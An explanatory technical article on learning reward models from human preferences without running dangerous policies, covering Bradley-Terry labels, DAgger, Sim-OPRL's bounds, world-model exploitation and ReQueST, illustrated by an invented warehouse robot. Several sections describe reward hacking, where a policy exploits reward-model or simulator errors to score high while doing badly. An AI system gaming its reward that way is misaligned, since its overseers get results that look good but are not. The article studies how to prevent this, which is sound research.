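# Gathering reward feedback without executing unsafe policies in the world

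## Why a learned reward needs labels on states that are dangerous to reach

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position or a patient's blood test results, and takes an action, which leads to another state. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment. Each step receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

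A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most practical tasks have no such measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula over a robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. The paper's solution is to learn the reward from people, who watch the agent's behaviour and label it. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the labels. A label may be a score, a tag such as "good" or "unsafe", or a preference comparison, in which a person sees two segments of behaviour and says which is better.

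The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write R(A) for the reward model's predictions added up over segment A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). It is 50% when the difference is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Under this formula, people almost never choose the option with the lower reward when the difference is large, so Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten.

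Under this formula, two reward models that agree on every labelled segment fit the labels equally well, no matter how much they disagree elsewhere.

### How the labels run out

Suppose the labels cover offline data, meaning a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Early in training, the policy behaves much like the recordings, and the reward model predicts well there. Training then changes the policy to raise the predicted reward. To do better than the recordings, the policy must at some point act differently from them, so it reaches states they do not contain. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this shift as a necessary part of learning from offline data. Coverage is how well the data include the states and actions that a given policy would visit, and it gets worse as the policy improves.

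The reward model extrapolates to states outside the recordings, where some of its predictions are too high and some too low. These errors don't cancel, because training pushes the policy towards high predictions whether or not they are correct. As optimisation gets stronger, the policy exploits the overestimates more thoroughly.

The outcome is reward exploitation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, where the policy scores high on the reward model but does badly by the person's real standard. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this relative to a base policy, roughly the one whose behaviour the labels describe. Exploitation occurs when the learned reward correlates with the real one on the states and actions the base policy visits, but optimising it produces a policy that earns less real reward than the base policy. The definition does not limit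 how far the two rewards may diverge where the base policy never goes. The earlier *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) considers a stricter requirement, that raising the learned reward never lowers the real one. It proves that this is almost unattainable, because over the set of all stochastic policies it holds only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically.

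Small errors also compound over a long run. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a policy that copies correct actions. If the policy errs at a rate ε on the recorded states and a run lasts H steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can take the agent to unfamiliar states where it keeps making mistakes. If someone supplies the correct actions at the states the policy itself visits, and the policy attains the same error rate there, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, H²ε is 100 mistakes and Hε is 1. These figures concern copied actions and do not carry over to learned rewards, but the reason for the gap does, since a low error rate on states someone else visited does not guarantee a low error rate on the states the policy visits.

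The natural remedy is to keep collecting labels as the policy learns. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of the policy's recent behavior, and they trained the reward model on the new comparisons while the policy continued to train. When they instead collected all the labels at the start, using a program in place of the human judges, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys. They concluded that feedback generally has to be collected throughout training. Their agents were trained in video games and a physics simulator, where a bad action does no real damage.

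Outside a simulator, the same loop requires the agent to do dangerous things so that somebody can label them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain that a learner with no prior knowledge and no model of consequences will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car that must go off a cliff before the agent can learn to keep away from the cliff. In medicine, the 2020 tutorial rules out treating patients with a partially trained policy.

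Existing recordings don't fill the gap either, because the people who make them are mostly trying to do the job properly. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) point out in *The Right Kind of Wrong* that large robot datasets consist mainly of successful behaviour and that failures on real hardware are expensive to collect. A reward model trained on such data therefore gets very few examples of what to avoid.

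### A warehouse robot

In an invented example, a robot carries parcels along an aisle that starts at position 0 and leads to a loading dock. The person wants the parcels as close to the dock as possible, so a run that ends at position 6 is worth 6 and one that ends at position 8 is worth 8. At position 9 the floor ends and the robot falls off the edge, which makes the run worth −100. All the recorded runs end between 0 and 6.

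People compare the recorded runs, and the reward model learns that a run's reward equals the position where it ends. This is exactly right between 0 and 6. A run to 9 has a predicted reward 1 higher than a run to 8, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the run to 9. Any person would choose the run to 8. A policy trained against this reward model drives to the dock and over it, for a predicted reward of 9 and a real reward of −100.

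This clearly meets the definition of exploitation in *Correlated Proxies*, even though the learned reward correlated perfectly with the real one on the recorded runs. If those runs ended equally often at each position from 0 to 6, their average real reward was 3, and optimisation reduced it to −100. More comparisons between 0 and 6 would not have helped, however many were added, because a reward model that follows the same line up to 8 and then drops sharply at 9 fits those labels just as well. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) reports the same kind of error in a simulated navigation task, where reward models extrapolated incorrectly and rewarded continuing past the goal.

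Labels on runs that reach the edge would correct the model. One such run might be enough in an aisle with ten positions, but a real robot sees through a camera and has to recognise the edge from many angles and in different light. Suppose it needs 200 labelled runs by the improving policy, and one in ten ends in a fall. The robot would fall 20 times while executing them.

### Harm in labelling, in gathering data and in use

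Those 20 falls are harm done while collecting labels. This harm is the most visible of three problems and the one most methods are designed to remove, but a method can eliminate it without reducing the other two.

If the warehouse team gives up the 200 real runs and has people label imagined runs from a simulator trained on recordings, no robot falls during labelling. But the simulator needs recordings of the area around the dock, so staff steer the robot there by hand for 2,000 runs. They misjudge the edge once in every 400 runs, which causes 5 falls during data collection. After deployment, the finished policy falls once in 1,000 runs, which adds 50 falls over a year of 50,000 runs. The team could truthfully report that its labelling was safe, but that report would leave out all 55 falls.

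The harms also accumulate differently. Reddy and colleagues observe that a simulator can serve any number of later tasks. If the team reuses it for ten, the 5 falls might average half a fall per task. Harm during labelling recurs with every new reward model. Harm after deployment grows with use, so a low accident rate in a short test can still mean many accidents over time.

### Ways to avoid paying in falls

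One approach is to label hypothetical trajectories, which a simulator generates and nobody carries out. A learned simulator, or world model, is trained on recorded data to predict what follows from an action. It produces clips of what the robot might do, people label the clips, and the reward model learns from simulated falls. ReQueST, the method of Reddy and colleagues, works this way. An acquisition function, which scores how informative a label on a given trajectory would be, can steer the simulator towards the clips most worth labelling. However, the simulator can predict wrongly where it lacks data. If its recordings stop at position 6, it may well show the robot rolling on at position 9 over a floor that does not exist, and the person will label the clip as good. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) studies this problem of model exploitation, in which a policy scores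 high only because the learned simulator predicts the wrong consequences. In the paper's illustration, an imagined agent reaches the exit of a maze in 3 steps instead of 7 by passing through a wall. A person asked which run did the task better may choose that one, and the label then reinforces the mistake.

Engineers can also build the simulator by hand, writing in the floor, the edge and gravity, and then let the simulated robot fall as often as they need. Nobody has to drive a real robot near the edge to collect data for the simulator, so this can also avoid most of the harm in gathering data. However, it takes engineering work, and the simulator may not be realistic. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues describe a recent version in which they reconstruct a real scene as a set of 3D objects, take one successful demonstration, and run scripts that disturb it to produce failures. The labels come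 automatically from the simulator's record of where everything is. Once the scene is built, producing another failure takes almost no work. Behaviour learned this way still has to carry over to the real world, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that it can where people are involved, since it is hard to simulate how a person would change strategy in response to a machine. They add that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

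The third approach, intervention, runs the real robot in the real aisle under a person's supervision. The person blocks a dangerous action before it takes effect or takes over the controls, and each decision to step in also serves as a label. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the person checks every action that the agent proposes. Researchers call an arrangement human-gated if the person decides when control changes hands and robot-gated if the machine does. Intervention doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulator, but if the person fails to step in, the robot really falls. The person must also be able to step in early enough to help, and a robot that reaches position 8 at full speed, rather than creeping towards it, may not leave time to brake. After deployment, the outcome depends on whether someone, or a program trained to imitate that person, keeps watching.

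### Collecting no new labels

There is also the option of leaving the labels as they are and holding the policy near the data. In its simplest form, training maximises

predicted reward − λ × (distance from the policy that produced the data)

When λ is zero, the policy maximises the reward model's output without any penalty. As λ grows, the policy comes closer to copying the recordings. Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind, which compares the two policies' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing the states and actions that each policy actually visits. This could matter in the warehouse, because a single changed decision at position 6, to go on instead of stopping, lets the policy reach all the states where the reward model is wrong. Pessimism is a related idea that penalises behaviour in proportion to the uncertainty about it.

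Restricting a policy to the states and actions that a reference policy visits reduces its performance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy against the worst real reward consistent with the known correlation between the proxy and the real reward. That worst case has no lower bound where the reference policy never goes, and the paper's guarantee covers only policies that stay within the range it visits. A warehouse robot under this restriction stops at position 6, where its recordings end. It never falls, but it also never uses the two safe positions beyond 6. If the recordings had ended at 3, it would have stopped at 3. The loss depends on how far the recordings extend, and its size can't be estimated from them because they contain nothing about the positions further on.

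People can still label existing recordings. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, 2023) draws comparisons from an offline dataset, which requires no physical runs and no accurate simulator. This makes better use of the data, but people still cannot label dangerous states that the recordings don't contain. It also remains unclear whether the agent will cause harm after deployment. Rahtz and colleagues note that without a simulator, the only way to estimate such an agent's safety may be to run it in the real environment and risk an accident.

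## What can be proved about labels collected in a learned simulator

The classic argument for labelling the states that a policy itself visits comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy the correct action an expert supplies in each state. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much the choice of states matters.

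Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. Over H steps, a policy with error rate ε on the expert's states can have a total cost up to H²ε higher than the expert's. If ε is instead the policy's error rate on the states it visits itself, the difference is at most uHε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When u is 1, this bound is Hε.

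With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, H²ε is 100, which is the largest loss a run can have, so that bound is uninformative. The other bound, uHε, is only 5 when u is 5. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run whatever the expert does next, u is close to 100 and uHε is almost as large as H²ε. So uHε helps least with the irreversible mistakes that make labelling dangerous, such as driving off the edge of the warehouse floor.

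### Letting the learner act

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reach a low error rate on the policy's own states. In the first round, the expert acts and the policy trains on the recording. In each later round, the current policy acts, the expert labels each state the policy reached with the correct action, and the policy trains again on the data from all rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of the policies has an excess cost of at most uHε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected.

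The proof assumes that the training method has "no regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. It also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a few runs per round, the number of rounds grows with u²H² instead. The guarantee weakens as ε grows, so some policy of the chosen type must be able to copy the expert well in all those states.

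Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were all much alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. The DAgger policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. The half-trained policy drove during those rounds, and whenever the kart fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track. A real vehicle has no such reset, and Ross and colleagues point out that when a system's dynamics are unknown, the only way to sample the states a policy reaches is to run the policy. Some later variants, surveyed in *Physical AI* (2026), let the expert take the controls when the policy struggles.

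DAgger also collects more labels than the method it is compared with, which could by itself explain a better result. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of the number of labels from the effect of which states are labeled. With 26,373 labels each, a policy trained on the teacher's states succeeded in 66.7% of attempts and one trained on the learner's states in 87.8%. Increasing the labels on the teacher's states to 111,555 raised that policy's success rate to only 78.8%.

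Theorists have since found both slower and faster growth than the squared rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the performance gap between learner and expert grows only linearly with H if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the class of policies under consideration includes the expert, and training maximises the probability of the expert's actions. Labels on the learner's own states cannot improve on this without further assumptions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for actions such as steering angles and motor forces, the error can grow exponentially with H, even for a learner that does as well as possible on the expert's states, and that longer demonstrations don't help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*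 (2025) concludes that no change to the learning procedure alone can avoid this. The case for data from beyond the expert's path is therefore strongest in physical control, where such data are also the most dangerous to collect.

### Rolling out the policy in a learned model

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) replaces the real run with a simulated one and the expert's actions with preference comparisons. Its method, Sim-OPRL, starts from offline data without rewards and proceeds as follows.

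1. Fit a transition model, which serves as the learned simulator, to the recordings. Keep every other transition model that explains the recordings nearly as well. Where these models disagree, the simulator is uncertain.
2. In the same way, keep every reward function that explains the labels so far nearly as well as the best one does.
3. For each of these reward functions, find the policy that would be best if it were the true one, using a cautious version of the simulator. The results form the set of plausibly optimal policies.
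4. From that set, choose the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, meaning that the remaining reward functions differ most about how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. Run both in the simulator, ask a person which trajectory is better, and return to step 2.

When the method has used all its allowed questions, it picks the policy with the best worst case over all the reward functions and transition models it has not ruled out.

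The method is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about transitions. It seeks out trajectories whose reward is uncertain, because a label can resolve that uncertainty, but avoids those where the simulator's predictions are uncertain, because a person comparing two clips cannot tell us whether the same thing would happen in the real world. *UBP2* (2026) describes a method that is optimistic about both. That makes sense for an agent that then runs its chosen trajectories in the environment and learns what happens, but running them brings back the physical risk.

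The warehouse robot's recordings end at position 6. If the remaining transition models predict different outcomes beyond that point, pessimism makes those positions unattractive in the simulator, and Sim-OPRL never collects feedback about the edge. It stays safe by avoiding unfamiliar positions, without using the person's judgment about falling.

Simulation adds new combinations of familiar steps. Pace and colleagues illustrate this with a small artificial problem, the Star MDP, in which every recorded trajectory includes the one state with a negative reward, so comparing recordings reveals little about that state. The simulator can join pieces of different recordings into a path that avoids the bad state, and a single comparison between this path and one that includes the state is very informative.

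### The two bounds

The natural rival is OPRL, Shin's method of asking about pairs of recorded trajectories. Pace and colleagues prove a bound for each method on the gap between the average total reward of the best possible policy and that of the learned one. In both cases

gap ≤ transition term + reward term

The transition term is the same for both:

H × R_max × C_T × √(a / N_o)

R_max is the largest total reward a run can earn, N_o is the number of recorded steps, and the quantity a grows slowly with the variety of transition models under consideration and with the confidence required. The coverage coefficient C_T measures how much larger the simulator's errors can be along the best policy's path than on the recordings. If the recordings come from the best policy, C_T is at most 1. If the best policy visits a state that the recordings lack, and the model class allows anything to happen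 there, C_T is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens in the warehouse, because the best policy stops at 8.

The reward terms differ:

- recorded pairs (OPRL): 2 × α × κ × C_R × √(b / N_p)
- simulated pairs (Sim-OPRL): 2 × κ × √(b / N_p)

N_p is the number of comparisons, b is for reward functions what a is for transition models, and κ depends on how sharply preferences respond to reward. The factor α is 1 when OPRL picks pairs at random and may be smaller when it picks the most uncertain pairs. C_R, the coverage coefficient for rewards, is the uncertainty about comparisons that involve the best policy's trajectories divided by the uncertainty about pairs of recorded trajectories.

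C_R appears because OPRL reduces uncertainty on the recordings but needs low uncertainty for the best policy, and C_R converts one into the other. Sim-OPRL doesn't need this conversion. Its target is the policy that would be best in the cautious simulator if the true reward were known. With high probability, the true reward is among the remaining reward functions, so the target policy is among the plausibly optimal ones. The method always asks about the most uncertain pair in that set, so comparisons involving the target policy are no more uncertain than the ones people are answering, whose uncertainty shrinks as 1/√N_p. One step is less rigorous than it appears, because the proof treats the labelled pairs as independent draws although the method chooses each pair based on earlier answers.

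Losing C_R can matter a great deal. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that coverage of whole trajectories can be exponentially worse than coverage of single steps, and that single-step coverage is not enough when the labels compare recorded trajectories. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two actions, and the policy that produced the recordings chose at random. The right action appears half the time at every step, so the coefficient for single steps is 2. The right sequence of 20 appears once in 2²⁰ runs on average, so the coefficient for trajectories is about a million. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes learning from recorded pairs computationally practical, but its guarantee still assumes bounded trajectory coverage.

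Part of Sim-OPRL's advantage over OPRL comes from asking better questions. It chooses questions that help identify the best policy, so it uses no labels to learn the rewards of trajectories that no good policy would follow. *OPRIDE* (2026) applies the same idea to recorded pairs, choosing those most informative about the optimal policy. Comparing Sim-OPRL only with OPRL therefore cannot separate the effect of simulated trajectories from the effect of better questions.

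### How model error raises the number of labels

N_p does not appear in the transition term, so no number of comparisons reduces it, unless the labels also serve to correct the simulator, as in the RENEW method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues. Call the transition term the model gap. To bring the total gap down to a chosen target, the reward term must fit into what the model gap leaves over, and the number of comparisons grows as

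1 / (target gap − model gap)²

If the target is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, a model gap of 5 allows a reward term of up to 15, while a model gap of 15 allows only 5. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the reward term, so the larger gap requires nine times as many. If 100 comparisons were enough in the better simulator, the worse one would need 900, and a simulator with a model gap of 19 would need 22,500. At a gap of 20, the formula gives no finite number. Pace and colleagues construct a case in which errors about reward and errors about transitions cancel each other, so that the learned policy beats the model gap, but nobody could rely on this in advance.

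The formula describes how the number of labels scales, but it gives a poor estimate of the number itself because κ becomes very large when some preferences are nearly certain. If total rewards range over 10 units of the Bradley-Terry formula, κ is about 22,000, and the number of labels grows with its square. In the warehouse, total rewards range over 108 units, from −100 for a fall to 8 for reaching the dock, and κ is roughly 10⁴⁷. The experiments needed far fewer labels than such large constants would imply.

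### Sim-OPRL in experiments

Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran each experiment six times. In these experiments, OPRL chooses the most uncertain recorded pairs. PbOP, an earlier method, runs its policies in the real environment (here, a program) and improves its transition model as it goes.

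| Environment | Recorded pairs (OPRL) | Simulated pairs (Sim-OPRL) | Real interaction (PbOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid of 16 squares | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah), random recordings | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The sepsis environment is a standard simulation of patients with a dangerous reaction to infection. A patient is in one of 1,440 states, defined by vital signs, blood glucose and whether the patient has diabetes. At each of 20 steps, the policy decides whether to give antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and a drug that changes blood pressure. Survival is worth +1 and death −1. Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many comparisons as OPRL and three times as many as PbOP. Outside a simulation, PbOP would have had to try its half-trained policies on real patients.

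In every environment, a program rather than a clinician answered these questions, comparing the two trajectories using the true reward function. The sepsis recordings were also favorable to learning, with 10,000 episodes from a nearly optimal policy that included some random variation. The variation is useful because the researchers found in the Star MDP that perfectly optimal recordings, where every trajectory was the same, made learning harder. A hospital's records contain such variation only to the extent that doctors have treated similar patients differently.

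Sim-OPRL's advantage over OPRL also depends on the data. With a budget of 30 comparisons and recordings of a randomly moving HalfCheetah, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and OPRL 47, a difference well within the margin of error. With recordings that included expert runs, the scores were 80 and 72. In the Star MDP, removing pessimism about transitions from either the simulated trajectories or the choice of the final policy made the results worse.

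The programs in these tests only approximated the method in the theorem. They used five neural networks for the transition model and five for the reward, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The set of plausibly optimal policies had only five members, one per reward network. The researchers set the strength of the pessimism by hand because nobody can compute the values the theory prescribes.

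### Why an imperfect simulator misranks policies

A bound on the loss of one chosen policy does not guarantee that the simulator ranks policies correctly in general. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) prove that it almost never does.

One definition treats model exploitation as a relation between two transition models, such as the real world and a simulator, for a given task and set of policies. The pair is exploitable if the set contains policies A and B such that A earns more than B under one model and B earns more than A under the other. For example, a simulated warehouse whose floor continues past position 8 is exploitable because driving to 9 earns more than stopping at 8 in the simulator but less in reality. The definition adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, replacing reward functions with transition models.

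The main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the two rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its value under each model. If some change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, then a small step in that direction and a small step back give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders, so the pair is exploitable. To avoid this, both values must rise and fall together everywhere. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one small region forces the two models to rank all policies identically.

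The theorem also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies and for the set of all nearly deterministic ones, so restricting attention to either set does not help. Restricting attention to a finite list of policies offers less protection than it does against reward hacking. Under mild conditions, an imperfect reward function always exists that never reverses the order of two policies on the list, but the paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for transition models.

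The theorem does not limit how small the reversals may be, and a simulator that swaps two almost equally good policies does little harm. The authors therefore add a tolerance t and count a reversal only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than t. They then derive a safe horizon within which no such reversal can occur:

safe horizon = [(1 + t) + √((1 − t)² + 4t/δ)] / 2

The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. The horizon is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The simulator's error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states.

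For a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2, or 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires an error of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. If the error stays at 0.01 and the effective horizon is 100, the bound on reversals is almost 50, and a policy can earn at most 100. These figures are worst cases. Some pair of models reaches the bound, but in two exploitable examples with a horizon of 10, the largest reversals found were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

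Because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, a single bad prediction can determine it. The warehouse simulator may be perfect from 0 to 6, but if it shows solid floor at 9, then δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + t, which is two steps for a tolerance of 1.

### Whether the results conflict

The exploitation theorem and the Sim-OPRL bound don't contradict each other. The theorem implies that some pair of policies in a large set is ranked in the wrong order. The bound limits how much the policy Sim-OPRL finally picks can lose, and that limit includes a transition term for the simulator's errors. A simulator can therefore misrank many pairs of policies and still lead to a good choice. Both results also get worse with the square of the horizon. In Sim-OPRL, the transition term contains H × R_max, and R_max equals H if the reward at each step can be as high as 1. In the exploitation paper,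 a looser rule of thumb puts the largest possible reversal at δ times the square of the effective horizon.

The safe horizon depends on the simulator's worst error anywhere, while C_T measures its errors along the best policy's path relative to its errors on the recordings. So Sim-OPRL can have a useful guarantee even if the simulator is badly wrong in places, provided that pessimism keeps the policy out of those places.

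Both guarantees concern average reward rather than unsafe states as such. A warehouse robot that stops at 8 in 99 runs out of 100 and falls in the other averages 6.92, which is higher than the average of 6 for a robot that always stops at 6. A person who wants no falls at all would have to make the penalty much larger than 100, which increases R_max and κ.

The positive result depends on assumptions that are hard to check outside a test environment. One is realisability, which means that the classes of functions the method searches contain the true transition function, the true reward and the best policy. This is easy to arrange in a grid of 16 squares, but nobody can verify it for a robot with a camera. If it fails, more data may only increase the confidence the method assigns to the wrong model.

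Calibrated uncertainty is probably the most fragile assumption. The proof needs the truth to lie within the range of models that the method keeps, and in practice that range comes from how much a few networks disagree. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreement to discard unreliable simulated trajectories and calls it a "practical proxy". Networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. If all five extend the warehouse floor past the edge, they don't disagree, so the penalty for uncertainty is zero and the pessimism doesn't protect the robot there.

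Finally, the theory requires the labels to follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward. This was nearly guaranteed when a program with access to that reward gave the answers. The theory also assumes that a person judges the trajectory as shown. A clinician who sees a simulated patient recover after a doubtful treatment may rate the clip lower because real patients would not recover. That answer may be medically sound, but the method will treat it as evidence that the recovery itself was bad.

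## Experiments in which a program stands in for the human labeller

Much of the evidence on labelling imagined behaviour comes from studies without a human labeller. Researchers take a task whose reward function they know, hide that function from the agent, and have a program use it to answer the questions a person would. Pace and colleagues tested Sim-OPRL this way.

### What a programmed labeller can test

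*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, explains why researchers use a program in place of a human labeller. People answer too slowly for researchers to try many variants of an algorithm. A person's reward function also isn't written down, so researchers can't score the finished agent against it. A program answers at once, and researchers know its reward function, which is hidden from the agent, so they can measure how much of that reward the agent earns. In a safety experiment, they also know where every unsafe state is and can count the ones that the reward model misses.

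The drawback is that a program doesn't make the errors people make when they are tired or find an image confusing, and two copies of it always agree. Lee and colleagues therefore built deliberately flawed labellers. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one chooses answers at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, one gives more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning, and others skip hard questions or declare a tie. The two algorithms they tested performed well with skipped and tied answers but often poorly with wrong ones. Wrong answers are likely in practice. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that a 10% error rate can significantly reduce performance and that human labellers disagree with each other about 25% of the time.

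Random errors may also be too easy a test. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people err mostly when two clips look alike or when an important detail is hard to see. They wrote programs whose errors cluster in such cases and used them to train simulated robots. In some settings the errors badly hurt RIME, a method designed to filter out random mistakes, and in most settings a method with no filter did better than RIME.

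People can also disagree with the reward function without making a mistake, because a segment that scores well can still look clumsy. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study with five volunteers. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total reward, even though the screen displayed both totals.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same method once with a program's labels and once with people's. The average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with the program and 75.5 with people. Most of the differences were small, but on one walking task the score fell from 108.1 with the program to 90.8 with people. The people judged clips from an ordinary physics simulator, in which objects look and move as they should. A learned simulator can produce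 blurred or impossible images, and this comparison did not test how well people would label those.

### How ReQueST works

ReQueST, the method of Reddy and colleagues, starts from a few labelled demonstrations and then proceeds as follows.

1. Record some behaviour, in these experiments mostly that of a policy acting at random, and fit a generative model to it. One part of the model covers starting states and the other predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together they assign a probability p(τ) to any trajectory τ.
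2. Construct the trajectory that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J is an acquisition function, log p(τ) is higher for trajectories that the generative model considers likely, and the constant λ sets the weight of this second term.
3. Ask the labeller to mark each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain an ensemble of four neural networks on all the labels collected so far, and return to step 2 until the labeller is satisfied with the reward model.
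5. Deploy an agent that uses model predictive control. It searches in the simulator for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, executes the first action, and searches again.

Step 2 is unusual because ReQueST gradually adjusts a trajectory's states and actions to raise the total, instead of picking a clip from a collection. With images, it adjusts a short numerical code that a decoder turns into a picture, because changing individual pixels would soon produce noise.

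The networks estimate the probability of each of the three labels, and the predicted reward is the average of three fixed values weighted by those probabilities. The agent's caution therefore depends on these values as well as on the labels. In the navigation task, a good step is worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe has a predicted reward of 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. In the driving task, the researchers set the values at 10, 0 and −1 so that the car would not drive too timidly. The same step then has a predicted reward of 8 − 0.1, or 7.9, and the agent takes it.

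In each round, ReQueST constructs one trajectory for each of four acquisition functions.

| Looks for | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | average over the steps of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) | Get labels where the m networks disagree |
| High reward | sum of the predicted rewards | Expose reward exploitation before deployment |
| Low reward | minus the sum of the predicted rewards | Add unsafe states, which are rare in the data |
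| Novelty | (1/N) Σ d(τ, τ′) over the N labelled trajectories τ′ | Cover behaviour unlike anything labelled so far |

In the first formula, pᵢ is network i's set of label probabilities, p̄ is the average over all the networks, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. With two networks and two labels, good and unsafe, the score is 0.37 if one network gives "unsafe" a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%. If both give it 50%, the score is zero because they agree, although neither prediction indicates whether the step is safe. The score also misses any error that all the networks share.

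Searching for trajectories with high predicted reward can reveal some of those shared errors. In the warehouse, every network trained on runs between 0 and 6 might predict that going further is better. The networks would then agree about position 9, so the uncertainty score there would be low. A trajectory built for high predicted reward would still go to 9, and if the simulator shows the fall, the labeller would mark it as unsafe.

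Reddy and colleagues include low predicted reward because it balances the training data, not because they regard it as a measure of how valuable a label is. The novelty function uses a distance d, the average of −exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖) over all pairs of states from the two trajectories, where f(s) is the code for state s. The expression equals −1 for identical states and approaches 0 as their codes move apart, so extra distance adds almost nothing once they are far apart. Novelty helps mainly at the start, when the networks have seen too few labels for their disagreement to be informative.

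### Digits, a trap and a racing car

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that could collect labels only on behaviour carried out in the training environment. One baseline followed the current reward model and the other acted at random. The researchers ran each experiment with three random seeds.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits, which involves no sequence of actions. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test only 0 to 4. The baselines had no images of the test digits, while ReQueST could generate them because the researchers had trained its generator on images of all ten digits. Unsurprisingly, ReQueST did much better. The labeller was a classifier that gave each image the label of the most similar examples in a labelled collection, so it labelled even smudges that a person would have refused to label.

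In the navigation task, a point moves around a square with sides of length 1, with a goal towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. The agent starts in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right during the test, where it has to get around the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states in a set of recorded trajectories, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap in 75% of runs and never reached the goal.

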